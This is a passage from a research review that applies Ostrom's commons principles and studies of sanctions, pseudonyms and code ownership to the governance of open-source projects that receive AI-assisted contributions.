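| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 35 to 3 |
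| Graduated sanctions | 13 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 25 to 11 |

Each row gives the four counts from a two-by-two table. For graduated sanctions, a case supports the principle if the community had them and succeeded (13 cases) or lacked them and failed (12). A case counts against it if the community succeeded without them (4) or failed despite having them (7). So 65% of the communities with graduated sanctions succeeded (13 of 20), compared with 25% of those without them (4 of 16). If sanctions and success were unrelated, a gap this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

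The result for accountable monitors is much stronger. Of the 28 communities whose monitors were users or answered to users, 27 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 10 whose monitors were not accountable in this way. A repository seems to meet this condition, because reviewers are protecting their own time. But contributors also depend on that time, and they usually can't dismiss a maintainer as the Valencian farmers could dismiss a syndic.

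The finding on accountable monitors also varied less between versions of the review. The earlier version, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009), drew on 112 studies and coded them somewhat differently. Its counts were 49 to 5 for accountable monitors and 40 to 8 for graduated sanctions. The ratio for monitors was about ten to one or better in both versions, while the ratio for graduated sanctions fell from five to one in the earlier version to little more than two to one in the later one. Because support for graduated sanctions depends this much on how cases are chosen and coded, the principle needs better evidence, some of which experiments can supply.

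There are several reasons to treat all these counts with caution. Researchers choose which communities to write about, and a long-lived success or a spectacular collapse makes a better subject than a fishery with middling results. Cox and colleagues left out cases with ambiguous outcomes, which probably exaggerates the contrast between success and failure. Only 36 of the 77 cases had usable information on both graduated sanctions and success. An author who knows Ostrom's list may also be more likely to notice a principle in a community that is doing well. The reviewers worked at Indiana University and took many of the studies from the library of a research workshop there, which had built the database behind Ostrom's list. To guard against their own bias, they followed the conclusions of each study's author where these differed from their own.

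The condition of a resource can also affect how people govern it. Cox and colleagues describe two statistical studies of village forests in India. In the first, by Agrawal and Yadama, forests were in better condition where villages had hired a guard for more months. In the second, by Agrawal and Chhatre, forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. The same difficulty will arise in comparing open-source projects, which may adopt strict rules because they are already overwhelmed.

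The principles also tend to occur together, which makes their separate effects hard to identify. Two forests in the hills of Nepal illustrate the difficulty. In Jylachitti, local households hired, paid and supervised two guards. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, villagers had no part in supervising them, and people were starting to take too much timber. The municipality had also banned villagers from harvesting anything in the Dhulikhel forest, even the fallen twigs and leaf litter they had always collected, so people may have ignored the guards because they thought the rules were unreasonable. Cox and colleagues suggest that one principle may work only where another is present, and prefer to read the whole list as a set of probabilities.

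Some researchers doubt that formal sanctions matter much where people already have strong ties. Frances Cleaver, who studied water management in western Zimbabwe, found that villagers would rather spend time negotiating a consensus than setting and imposing penalties. The village that managed its water best also shared labour and had the liveliest social life. These findings are a fair objection to treating penalties as essential, but they offer little guidance to a project dealing with strangers.

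### Penalties in the old rule books

Most of the case studies cover a few decades at most. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) covers a much longer period, using the written rules of 24 historical commons (ten Dutch, seven Spanish and seven English). The researchers chose commons that had lasted a long time and had recorded new or changed rules in at least three different years.

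Some of these commons had the kind of rising penalty that Ostrom described. In 1806 the Dutch common of Raalterwoold charged 2 gulden for a first offence of collecting manure, 6 for a second, and 12 for each one after that. In Coevorden, a person who put unbranded animals on the common paid 1 daalder, then another if he hadn't branded them within eight days of a new warning. After a third warning he lost the animals. Raalterwoold also had a rule, from 1704, for punishing its monitors. Sworn officials who failed to report illegal grazing or turf-cutting had to pay four times the offender's fine.

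But graduated sanctions were rare, accounting for 7% in the Dutch commons, 1% in the Spanish ones and none in the English ones. Only 42% of the Dutch rule entries and 45% of the Spanish ones included any sanction, compared with 79% of the English ones. De Moor and colleagues conclude that graduated sanctions were less important than Ostrom suggested, and that commoners reserved them mainly for immediate threats to the resource. In Coevorden, which had the most graduated sanctions, a quarter of them dealt with unbranded horses, poorly buried animals and neglected fences and ditches.

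Part of this disagreement is about definitions. De Moor and colleagues class penalties that vary with the circumstances or the offender's position, such as a higher fine at night, separately as "differentiated" sanctions. These made up 27% in Spain. Ostrom's wording covers penalties that depend on "the seriousness and context of the offense", so she would presumably have counted some of these as graduated. The distinction matters for a repository because its maintainers can match a penalty to the seriousness of an offence even if they never deal with the offender again.

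Written rules also don't show how people enforced them. De Moor and colleagues studied only formal sanctions, because informal ones left no trace in the archives. Their data would not include a detective who let someone off for a bottle of sake, or a guard who charged a few pennies when the rules allowed much more, as at Castellón. A commons with one flat fine in its rules may therefore have used a good deal of discretion. The low figures are good evidence that long-lived commons didn't need to write down a scale of penalties, but weaker evidence of how they treated first offenders.

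De Moor and colleagues suggest that the English commons used more sanctions because manor courts made the rules, with less involvement from the commoners. Dutch and Spanish users had more say, so they may have understood the reasons for a rule and felt more responsible for the land. This is plausible, and if it is right, a project whose contributors help write its AI policy should need to punish fewer of them. But the three countries differed in many other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they had few cases, concentrated in particular regions. Because they chose only long-lived commons, the data can't show whether having fewer sanctions helped commons last longer.

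### People who couldn't easily leave

Nearly everyone in these studies lived beside the resource and needed it. Ostrom chose her cases partly for that reason. She studied groups of 50 to 15,000 people who were "heavily dependent" on a shared resource for their income, and said they weren't a random sample. She compared herself to a biologist who picks an organism in which a process is unusually easy to see, and she expected the effort to organise to be somewhat exaggerated in such places. The cases are therefore good for studying how self-government works, but they can't show how often it succeeds or whether it would work among people who didn't depend on the resource.

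The people who used these systems expected to stay because their land and families were there. They farmed the same plots every year and expected their children to inherit them, so work on a canal or pasture made sense even if the benefits came decades later. Reputation also carried over from one part of life to another. A man who stole water would have to deal with the same neighbours when he needed help or wanted to bargain.

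In Japan, the state also made it hard to leave. McKean writes in *Making the Commons Work* that under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1600 to the 1860s, everyone was registered to a place and the authorities tightly controlled movement. Households were bound into groups of five to ten, and every member was liable for the others' taxes and offences. McKean calls this system unjust but efficient, and has little doubt that it helped villages enforce the rules of their commons. Villages wrote those rules themselves, and had probably invented the system too before the shoguns made it official. Even so, some of the good behaviour that Ostrom admired rested on a kind of pressure that isn't among her eight principles. Requiring someone to vouch for a newcomer is a very mild form of this pressure, since the person vouching risks some of their own reputation.

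These communities could also be harsh to the people they excluded. McKean reports that in some Japanese villages, more than half the population, including tenants, servants and outcastes, had no right to use the commons. Groups could misuse ostracism, their heaviest penalty. *Ostracism in Japan* (Ramseyer and Rasmusen, 2022) examines court cases brought by people whose communities had shunned them. Most of the plaintiffs had been targeted by groups that wanted to extort property, hide the community's own wrongdoing or harass rivals. The cases can't show how common such abuse was, because actual offenders tended not to sue, but they do show why someone facing a ban needs a way to appeal.

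The cases cover newcomers, who matter most for AI-assisted changes, in less detail, but the communities Ostrom described were generally careful about admitting them. An outsider who bought land in Törbel got no right to the pastures, and the existing members decided whether to let him in. In the northern Philippines, farmers ran irrigation associations called *zanjeras*, whose members owed several weeks of hard labour a year to rebuild dams and clear canals. Some of these associations screened anyone who wanted to buy a share or become a tenant to make sure they understood the work, and a few required a signed agreement. The agreement resembles the sign-off in a software project, but the associations' rules usually allowed them to expel a member who didn't do the work and confiscate the land, while a project has nothing comparable to take from someone who sends one patch.

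Some communities have less firm boundaries. In the Sahel, groups of herders have overlapping zones and negotiate access to some areas as needed. Cox and colleagues cite this as an example of the looser boundaries that some critics of Ostrom prefer. Of these cases, it is perhaps the closest to a project that accepts occasional outside contributions, although the herders negotiate with groups that have land and access of their own to offer.

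Ostrom's evidence is limited to situations in which users could seriously harm one another. She left out "asymmetrical pollution problems", such as a factory that fouls the water of a village downstream. Two farmers on a canal each have a reason to hold back, because each can harm the other. Regular contributors to a project are in something like this position, since they all wait for the same reviewers. A person who submits one AI-generated change and leaves is more like the factory. They can take up an afternoon of a maintainer's time, and no one in the project can do much to harm them in return.

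## Experiments and models of graduated sanctions

In the field studies, communities chose their own penalties, sometimes because the resource was already in trouble. Researchers running an experiment can set the penalties themselves and see how people respond.

### Groups in the laboratory

In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (2024), van Klingeren and Buskens tested Ostrom's fifth principle directly. People played a common-pool resource game in which they could punish one another. The penalty either depended on how often the offender had broken the rules before or was strict regardless of past offences. The researchers also varied whether they imposed the type of sanction or let the players choose it.

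In the experiment, graduated sanctions worked better than strict ones in the long term. This favours Ostrom's view of graduated sanctions, for which the historical rule books gave little support. The results only partly supported her view of collective choice, that people cooperate more under a rule they have chosen. The long term matters because a penalty that depends on someone's record takes time to build up, and a person who offends once and leaves will face only the lightest one.

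Three decades earlier, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had run experiments for *Covenants with and without a Sword* to test whether people can keep agreements about a shared resource when nobody outside the group enforces them. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that covenants were only words without a sword behind them. In some groups, members could talk, either once or repeatedly. In others, they could punish each other repeatedly but not talk, and in others they talked once and could punish each other afterwards. The researchers concluded that self-governance is possible.

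Separating communication from punishment is useful because players who can punish may not agree on what deserves it. *The Hard Problem of Cooperation* argues that the option to punish isn't an institution in Ostrom's sense unless shared rules guide its use. Communication reliably increases cooperation in experiments, partly because it lets people establish such rules. A maintainer can block an account in seconds, but a first-time contributor may never have discussed with anyone in the project what counts as a careless submission, and a posted policy helps only if the contributor reads it.

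### When a light first penalty helps

Graduated sanctions leave room for cooperation to recover after a violation or a false accusation. Game theorists have often studied a much harsher rule, the grim trigger, under which one violation ends cooperation for good. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) points out that a single false accusation is enough to destroy cooperation under this rule.

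Reviewers can easily misjudge whether a contributor understood a change. Suppose they wrongly flag one honest change in twenty. If one flag means a ban, a careful contributor will be banned after 20 changes on average. If it takes three flags, the average rises to 60, and higher still if old flags expire. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) allows for this kind of expiry in a two-player model, where each player's count of offences can fall over time.

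Harsh penalties can also drive away people the group needs. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) models people who repeatedly use a depletable resource. In the model, cooperation is most stable when sanctions are moderate, because very severe ones can make partners withdraw. An open-source project that loses a regular contributor this way may also lose a future reviewer.

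Other models use "graduated" in a different sense. *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* (Couto, Pacheco and Santos, 2020) bases the fine on how many people in a group are free-riding, regardless of each person's record. Simulated players meet in groups of four, and each can pay a tenth of their endowment towards a common target. If fewer than three pay, everyone in the group risks losing what they have left. Some players also pay a tax to fund an institution that fines free-riders. Under the graduated rule, the fine rises steeply around the point where the group is about to miss its target.

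When the risk of a loss was low, graduating both fines and taxes more than tripled the share of groups that reached the target, compared with keeping both fixed. Graduating only the fines led more players to contribute but did little to increase the number who paid for enforcement. More players paid for it when the tax was also graduated, which kept enforcement costs low when there was little to punish.

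A project could copy this by limiting newcomers more tightly while careless submissions are common and relaxing the limits when they become rare. Maintainers would have less to enforce in those periods and wouldn't need a record of each contributor. But a limit on newcomers also affects the careful ones, whereas the fines in the model apply only to free-riders.

A fine can also grow with the size of the offence, as it does in *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning* (2024), by Zosh, Pape and colleagues. Four simulated agents each harvest between 0 and 5 units of a resource and share the damage. They do best as a group if each takes 2, but selfish agents learn to take 5. A simulated planner tries many sets of fines to find the one that leaves the agents best off as they learn from experience. In another version, the agents vote between two parties that propose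 fines. The largest possible fine is 10.

| How the fines work | Fine for taking 3 | For taking 4 | For taking 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner sets them, the money is lost, and agents learn about each harvest level separately | 0.92 | 2.13 | 2.42 |
| Planner sets them, the money is lost, and agents expect similar harvests to have similar results | 0.99 | 1.70 | 10 |
| Planner sets them, the money returns to the group, and agents expect similar harvests to have similar results | 0.80 | 10 | 9.99 |
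| Agents vote on them | 2.92 | 1.75 | 5.53 |

Only the second row looks much like graduated sanctions, with a mild fine for taking slightly too much and a severe one for the worst offence. The fines chosen by vote oddly included one of 2.70 for taking just 1 unit. The simulation is better evidence of when graduated fines might emerge than of whether they work best. The fines in the first two rows each recovered about 91% of the welfare lost to selfish harvesting, and those chosen by vote recovered 81%.

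The planner can be harsh in the third row because the group gets the money back. A ban from a project is more like the first two rows, because nobody gains the standing that the banned person loses. Even the harsh planner kept the fine for taking 3 low. A heavy fine for taking 3 might also have deterred agents from taking 2, the right amount. Similarly, a newcomer banned for a borderline patch may decide that contributing at all is too risky.

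In *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (2013), Shimao and Nakamaru simulated 2,500 players who could punish others for contributing too little. Strict punishment, which is severe for anyone below a threshold, produced more cooperation when players kept the same neighbours, while graduated punishment did better when they met at random. In both versions, a punished player bears the full penalty, and a low score makes that player more likely to change behaviour. Passing contributors to a repository seem closer to the random case, which might suggest treating them gently, provided they also bear the penalty and respond to it.

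### Cheap pseudonyms

These studies vary the penalty, but all of them assume that it reaches the offender, who remains in the game and can respond to it. When the penalty depends on past conduct, the offender must also keep the same identity. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* models a penalty that increases with the number of past offences. A person who opens a new account resets that number to zero.

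In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model what happens when people can freely change their names. Many players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, they get 1 each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done. After each round, some players leave and the same number of newcomers join.

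If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round and cooperating with everyone else, including newcomers. This stops working when players can change names freely, because a player can cheat and then return as a newcomer. If the community instead ended all cooperation after any offence, a single mistake or malicious player would end it for everyone.

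A more robust solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers accept this so that they can become established themselves. Nobody then wants to give up a good reputation and be treated as a newcomer again. Newcomers who have done nothing wrong are cheated too, because the other players can't tell them from returning offenders.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. If a share α of the players leaves after each round, the community loses α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would have produced. The loss is about 5% if a tenth of the players leave and 11% if a fifth do. The proof covers values of α below 0.3, and a project with many one-time contributors may well have higher turnover.

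The model also understates the risk from people who contribute only once. Its players never know when they will leave, so they always have some reason to protect their reputations. Friedman and Resnick acknowledge that players who choose when to leave may cheat just before they go. Someone who submits one AI-assisted change and plans no others is already about to leave, so he would have little to lose in that project even under a permanent name.

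Wibral (2014), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, tested the effect of new identities on 288 undergraduates in a market game rather than a commons game. In each of 20 rounds, a buyer could send up to 10 units to a seller. The experimenter tripled the amount, the seller decided how much to return, and the buyer rated the seller. Genuine newcomers joined during the game, and in some sessions sellers could also erase their ratings and appear as new.

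Where sellers could erase their ratings, buyers sent "new" sellers 4.88 units on average, compared with 7.38 where sellers couldn't. About 90% of the "new" sellers were old ones who had erased their ratings, and buyers lost 10% on average by dealing with them. Genuine newcomers gave buyers a 40% profit, but buyers couldn't tell which sellers they were.

Buyers still trusted new sellers enough that cheating remained profitable. When sellers could change identity, those with mostly bad ratings earned 20.74 per round, and those with mostly good ratings earned 18.39. When they couldn't, the two groups earned about the same. Buyers' distrust of newcomers therefore put honest ones at a disadvantage but was too weak to deter cheats. The same could happen in code review if reviewers are a little slower or colder with every unknown account but still read whatever it sends.

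### The cost of a new account

An example, again with invented numbers, shows when a ban deters careless submissions. Suppose a careless submission is worth 1 to its sender, whether or not maintainers catch it, and they catch half of them. An established contributor would lose standing worth 40 if banned, so his expected loss from each careless submission is 20. This is far more than the gain, so the threat of a ban deters him.

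A newcomer has no standing to lose and can replace his account at a cost of 0.5. His expected loss is 0.25, so his expected net gain is 0.75 each time. Replacing an account would have to cost more than 2 to deter him.

A ban generally deters someone if the chance of detection times the loss from the ban is greater than the gain from breaking the rule. That chance may be low for AI slop because it looks competent.

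| Careless submissions that maintainers catch | Expected loss for an established contributor | Expected loss for a newcomer | Account cost needed to deter newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20 | 0.25 | More than 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 0.05 | More than 10 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.8 | 0.01 | More than 50 |

In the last row, a ban doesn't deter even the established contributor, and catching more careless work would take more review time.

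Graduated sanctions make replaceable accounts a bigger problem. If maintainers catch half of all careless submissions and ban an account on the third one they catch, a newcomer can send six on average before he loses it. To deter him, getting a new account would have to be more trouble than those six submissions are worth to him. An established contributor could also exploit the warnings, by sending careless changes until the second warning and then stopping. But a warning is embarrassing for someone whom the other developers know, while someone who is about to discard his account has much less reason to care.

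All of this assumes that the newcomer wants to come back. If he doesn't, he has no need to replace the account, and a ban doesn't hurt him in that project. A burden can influence him only if he has to bear it before his first submission.

Honest newcomers would also bear the entry cost. In the earlier submission model, a merged change was worth 3 to the contributor, and writing it with an AI tool took 0.1 of effort. With an entry cost of 2, submitting a single change would be worthwhile only if it had at least a 70% chance of merging, up from 3%. Contributors who wrote code by hand needed a similar chance, 67%, so the entry cost would restore the old filter, which also kept out useful fixes. But a newcomer who planned to send ten changes would need only a 10% chance for each, because the entry cost would be spread over all ten. An entry cost is therefore much better at keeping out one-time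 contributors than at keeping out bad changes.

A money fee may also fail to deter the rich. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which a fee matters only a hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones. Since cheating once gains a player 1, the fee would have to exceed 100 to deter the rich. But a poor player can expect to gain at most about 10 from a lifetime in the game, and so would never join at that price. Slow registration avoids charging money but wastes everyone's time.

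Dues could instead take the form of useful work. In Friedman and Resnick's model, the most efficient dues benefit established players, while having newcomers start with low stakes wastes more. A project might ask newcomers to test someone else's change before it reviews theirs. This would save reviewers some time, but only if the newcomers did the testing properly, which someone would also have to check.

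Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted organisation would give each person only one in a given community, and encryption would stop the organisation from learning which identifier belonged to whom. Other people could immediately trust a newcomer who used one, because someone who had misbehaved couldn't return under a second. Anyone could still join under an ordinary name, but would face more suspicion. Requiring an existing member to vouch for each newcomer has a similar effect, since a banned person would have to find another sponsor.

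The identifier could also cover several groups, so that exclusion from one could lead to exclusion from the rest. In software, this would give a one-time contributor something to lose if they wanted to contribute to other projects. It would also make a mistaken ban much more serious and increase the need for appeals.

### From student groups to repositories

Laboratory experiments are particularly good at showing cause and effect. Wibral's two markets differed only in whether sellers could erase their ratings, so this option must have caused the lower trust, apart from chance differences between sessions. Comparing two real projects gives weaker evidence of cause, because they differ in more than their rules.

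Experiments can also show how strangers start to cooperate. *Learning from regulatory failure*, a study of a simulated foraging task, notes that researchers often use university students to see how people behave before they have experience with systems like the one simulated. In the game, participants share a scarce resource, and each person's result depends on what the others do. These features are enough to study how people learn to share a resource, and reviewers' time has them too.

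In a common-pool game, all the players suffer if the resource collapses, so the game leaves out the contributor who uses up review time and never returns. A better experiment would have some players who stay for the whole game and others who take from the resource once and leave.

Offences are also easy to see in the laboratory. Wibral's buyers knew immediately how much a seller had returned, but a code reviewer may need an hour to decide whether a change is careless, and may still be wrong. An experiment that reveals offences automatically can't show whether graduated sanctions are worth the work of enforcing them. The stakes are different too. Wibral's participants earned about €12 for an hour in separate cubicles, while a developer's reputation can affect job offers and friendships for years.

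People may also behave better than a calculation based on deterrence predicts. In the final round of Wibral's market with erasable ratings, 11 of the 34 sellers who received anything gave the buyer a profit of at least 50%, although they had no future sales to protect. Some people who send a project only one change will likewise check it carefully without the threat of a penalty. Others won't know their change is careless because they can't read the code the AI tool produced, and a larger penalty wouldn't help them recognise the problem.

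## Statistical studies of ownership and governance before coding agents

Between 2010 and 2016, several research teams compared records of who changed a project's code with records of its bugs. If people who barely know a piece of code tend to damage it, the pieces that many such people have changed should have more bugs. The teams mostly found this pattern, but they disagree about what it means.

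### Measuring a person's share

Many of these studies use the measures from *Don't Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011). A person's share of a component is the proportion of its changes that they wrote over some period, such as the time since the last release. Contributors are minor if their share is below 5% and major if it is above. The component's ownership is the largest share held by any one person.

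Suppose developers changed the date component of the calendar library 50 times before its latest release.

| Developer | Changes written | Share | Type of contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 60% | Major |
| Ben | 12 | 24% | Major |
| Chen | 4 | 8% | Major |
| Dita and three others | 1 each | 2% each | Minor |

Ownership is 60%, and the component has three major contributors and four minor ones.

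An engineer's ownership share stands in for their knowledge of the code, which a repository doesn't record. Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, counted changes instead of lines because they assumed that an engineer has to know a file to change even one line of it, which was a fair assumption about code that people wrote by hand.

### From Windows to open source

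Bird and colleagues studied Windows Vista and Windows 7, treating each compiled program or library as a component. In both systems, the number of low-expertise contributors and the top owner's share were related to faults before release and failures after it. Components with more low-expertise contributors had more faults. Adding the ownership measures also improved a statistical model that already included standard code measures such as size.

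In an earlier report from the same group, *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (2010), Gall, Devanbu and colleagues compared Vista with the programming tool Eclipse and the Firefox browser. The relationship between ownership and failures was strongest in Vista, weaker in Eclipse and weakest in Firefox. They suggested that the more a project works in an open-source style, the more its failures depend on team size rather than ownership.

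*Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, 2014) then tested the idea on seven Java projects, using rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations between the number of minor contributors to a package since the last release and its number of bugs ranged from 0.27 to 0.77. But large packages tend to have more of both. Controlling for package size reduced the correlations to between 0.13 and 0.47, and four of the seven were too weak to distinguish from chance, partly because there were few packages to compare.

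The direction of the relationship could also depend on the period of changes counted. In Equinox, which is part of Eclipse, packages with a higher top share had more bugs when the researchers counted only changes since the last release, but fewer when they counted the whole history.

Foucault's team had also analysed single files, and Greiler and colleagues objected that it had kept the 5% cut-off for them even though a file has far fewer contributors than a Windows library. In a file with ten changes, one change is a 10% share, so nobody can be a minor contributor. Greiler and colleagues raised the cut-off to 50% and studied files in four Microsoft products. The correlations between minor contributors and bugs ranged from 0.26 to 0.50. Files in which nobody had made most of the changes had six times as many bugs on average as files with a strong owner.

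They also used ownership to predict which files had bugs. Typically, about 74% of the files their model flagged had bugs, but it found only 38% of all the files with bugs because it could detect nothing unusual about the ownership of the rest. A model based only on the number of edits did much worse, so the result wasn't just due to frequently edited files having more bugs.

Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015), in *On the usefulness of ownership metrics in open-source software projects*, repeated the open-source study with better data, identifying bug fixes by hand in seven projects written in six languages, including Rails and jQuery. This time the number of minor contributors correlated clearly with bugs in every project, with correlations from 0.56 to 0.80. However, this number was almost interchangeable with the total number of developers, so it added nothing to a headcount. In each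 project, the best predictor of bugs was the number of developers, the number of changes or the amount of code.

This overlap comes from how people take part in open source. Between 50% and 79% of the developers in these projects were minor contributors to everything they worked on. In Windows, most developers were major contributors to at least one component, so a minor contributor was usually a colleague who was a major contributor to another component.

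The 2015 study also counted passing contributors separately from regulars working outside their usual area. The separate counts didn't predict bugs any better, as they should have if passing contributors did much more damage. This is mildly reassuring about strangers, but a major limitation is that the study covers only changes that maintainers accepted, so it can't show how much work it took to keep the bad ones out.

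### Counting reviews as well

A measure based on authorship treats a senior developer who reviews everything and writes little as a minor contributor. *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) added a second share for reviewing. In one version, all the reviewers of a change divide the credit equally. Suppose Dita reviewed 20 of the 50 changes to the date component, each with one other person. She gets half the credit for each, or 10 out of 50, so her reviewing share is 20%, which makes her a major reviewer even though she is a minor author.

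The researchers studied six releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and OpenStack, which runs cloud services. They included only components in which every change had gone through review. Depending on the release, 67% to 86% of the people who contributed to a component had only reviewed its changes. In Qt, core developers had written nothing in about half of the components, but they had reviewed changes in at least 92% of them.

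Components with bugs after release tended to have a higher proportion of people who were both minor authors and minor reviewers. This still held in five of the six releases after the researchers controlled for component size and how much the component had changed. In four releases, components with a higher proportion of minor authors who were major reviewers were less likely to have bugs.

So having written little of a component may not be a problem for someone who knows it from reviewing. Thongtanunam and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny for changes from people who have neither written nor reviewed much of the component. This advice would cover most newcomers, whether or not they use an AI tool.

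Their model has a weakness similar to the one in the open-source studies. It leaves out the number of contributors, which was too strongly correlated with these proportions to include, so some of the apparent effect of inexperience may come from having many people work on the same code.

### Did ownership make the code better?

Simple components may have both clearer ownership and fewer bugs. Suppose one component has 10,000 lines, 20 minor contributors and 20 bugs, while another has 1,000 lines, two minor contributors and two bugs. The component with more minor contributors has more bugs, but both have two bugs per thousand lines. Controlling for size fixes this problem but not a similar one, which is that difficult code may both need more specialists and be easier to get wrong.

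Bugs can also create minor contributors. If ten people each fix one bug in a file, they may all be minor contributors because the file was buggy. Greiler and colleagues therefore excluded bug fixes when they calculated ownership. Their results were very similar with the fixes included, so bug fixing can't account for most of the pattern.

Some direct evidence suggests that unfamiliarity with code slows people down. *Governing the Commons* (2024), a software study that shares its title with Ostrom's book, describes Borg and colleagues' analysis of 40 company repositories. In low-quality code, people who owned little of it needed 45% more time for small changes and 93% more for large ones. This supports the idea that knowledge of the code matters, although the analysis measured time rather than bugs.

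However, a study by Rahman and Devanbu, cited by Foucault and colleagues, looked at individual lines and found that code involved in bugs was strongly associated with a single developer's work. This fits the view that code improves when more people look at it, and that a sole owner can miss their own mistakes.

Interviews at Microsoft help reconcile these findings. The Office team discouraged strong ownership, and its engineers worked on many files, but an expert in the area always heard about a change and approved it. Engineers told Greiler and colleagues that they worried when they were surprised to find several people changing a file, but not when the file was meant to be shared. They cared whether someone who knew the code was paying attention, even if that person hadn't written most of it.

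The best test would be to strengthen ownership in some components, leave others alone and compare the bugs that followed. According to *Code Ownership* (2024), no study had yet examined whether enforcing strong ownership reduced the risk of defects. The existing evidence justifies closer review of changes from people who don't know the code, but is too weak to justify a rule that only owners may write it.

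### Open-source projects as commons

Charles Schweik and Robert English studied why some open-source projects continue while people abandon others, whereas the defect studies assume that a project survives. They used a framework developed by Ostrom to choose what to measure. *Preliminary steps toward a general theory of Internet-based collective-action* (Schweik and English, 2013) describes a project as common property, because certain developers control what goes into the next release even though anyone can use the code.

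Their data came from SourceForge, then the largest host for open-source projects. They had basic records for 174,333 projects in 2009 and invited the administrators of 50,000 to answer a survey. They received 1,403 usable replies, a response rate of under 3%, so the answers may not represent projects in general. They oversampled to get enough replies from abandoned projects, which most earlier research had ignored.

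Schweik (2013), in *Sustainability in Open Source Software Commons*, reports that most projects had one to three developers. Projects that survived after their first release typically had useful software, a community of users, clear goals and tasks of different sizes. Compared with abandoned projects, they also tended to gain one developer. In over 58% of the successful projects, a developer had joined from another continent, often without meeting the others in person, which suggests that strangers could come to trust one another through their work online.

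Most projects had few formal rules and a single leader who made the decisions. Schweik advises leaders to keep rules light, though he found some signs that larger teams became more formal. These findings suggest that small projects can survive without following Ostrom's third principle, that people should help make the rules they live by. But they provide little evidence about large projects, because very few projects in the data had ten or more developers.

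The study provided little evidence about her other principles. A team of two hardly needs graduated sanctions, and each member can see what the other is doing. Projects generally limited who could change the code directly, so few without this boundary were available for comparison. Success was also measured by whether work on the software continued. A project could therefore succeed without ever receiving an outside contribution, and one with exhausted reviewers would count as a success until they stopped.

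Earlier research had suggested that developers contribute partly to show their skills to employers, but Schweik and English's respondents did not rate this as important. Schweik thinks this is because most of the teams were so small. The finding is some evidence against the idea that reputation keeps contributors in line, though respondents may still have cared about their reputation among fellow developers.

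*Open Source Software Sustainability* (2022) examines projects in the Apache Incubator, where new projects prepare to join the Apache Software Foundation. The outcome is clearer for these projects because the researchers could use outside records of which ones had succeeded. The researchers trained a language model to find statements of rules and norms ("institutional statements") in the projects' written records. They used these statements, along with the networks of who worked and communicated with whom, to model which projects would last.

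This approach can give much more detail than a survey about how people discuss rules. It could help test collective choice, for example, by showing whether ordinary contributors take part in those discussions. But a statement that reviewers must approve every change doesn't show that they do, so the approach provides weaker evidence about monitoring and sanctions. Data from the Incubator also can't show whether nesting helps, since all its projects work within the same foundation. The researchers left experimental tests to future work.

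### How contributors earned write access

In many open-source projects, contributors gained responsibility in stages, by repeatedly sending patches and going through review. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* describes how newcomers learned the project's conventions and structure this way, while maintainers learned how good the newcomers' judgement was and how they responded to criticism. Those who kept going could eventually become maintainers, though some projects have since closed this path.

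Foucault and colleagues explain that Subversion, which many projects used before Git, recorded only the person who committed a change. If a newcomer sent a patch, the history showed the name of the core developer who applied it. Write access therefore brought public credit as well as authority. Git records the author separately, so a first-time contributor now gets this credit immediately.

Projects gave code owners different amounts of authority. At Mozilla, which makes Firefox, the owner of a module had to review and approve every contribution to it. In Mono, a programming platform, the author of new code automatically became its owner, and others had to discuss changes with that person. The Jenkins project, which makes a tool for building and testing software, preferred shared ownership.

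This sequence made sanctions matter because it gave contributors something to lose. A reputation for careless patches could waste the months of work someone had already put in toward write access, and those who had write access could have it revoked. Reviewers also checked every patch along the way, so the project had a record of each person's work before trusting them with more.

AI tools may weaken the threat of a ban even for people who intend to stay. In the earlier example, an established contributor had standing worth 40. Suppose a project grants that standing after 20 good patches, and each takes 2 units of effort to write by hand. A banned contributor would need 40 units of effort to earn it again under a new name. If an AI tool reduces the effort to 0.1 per patch, they would need only 2. If maintainers catch half of all careless submissions, the expected loss from a ban would fall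 from 20 to 1, which is no more than the contributor gains from one careless submission.

The real loss would be larger, because a banned contributor also loses working relationships, and 20 reviews may take a year however quickly someone produces patches. The waiting and the relationships therefore now provide most of the deterrent. A project that wants to preserve that deterrent could give more weight to how long people have been involved and how well they review, and less to how many patches they have sent.

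Even before AI tools, most contributors never got far along this path, so they had little standing to lose. At least half of the developers in each project in Foucault's 2015 study made only minor contributions. A surviving SourceForge project typically gained just one developer.

### When the named author prompted the code

The older measures can give strange results if people no longer need to know a file to change it. Suppose a newcomer who can't read the date component has an agent make 40 small changes to it, and the maintainers merge them all. He now has 40 of the 90 changes, or 44%, and Ana's share has fallen to 33%, so he ranks as the component's top owner.

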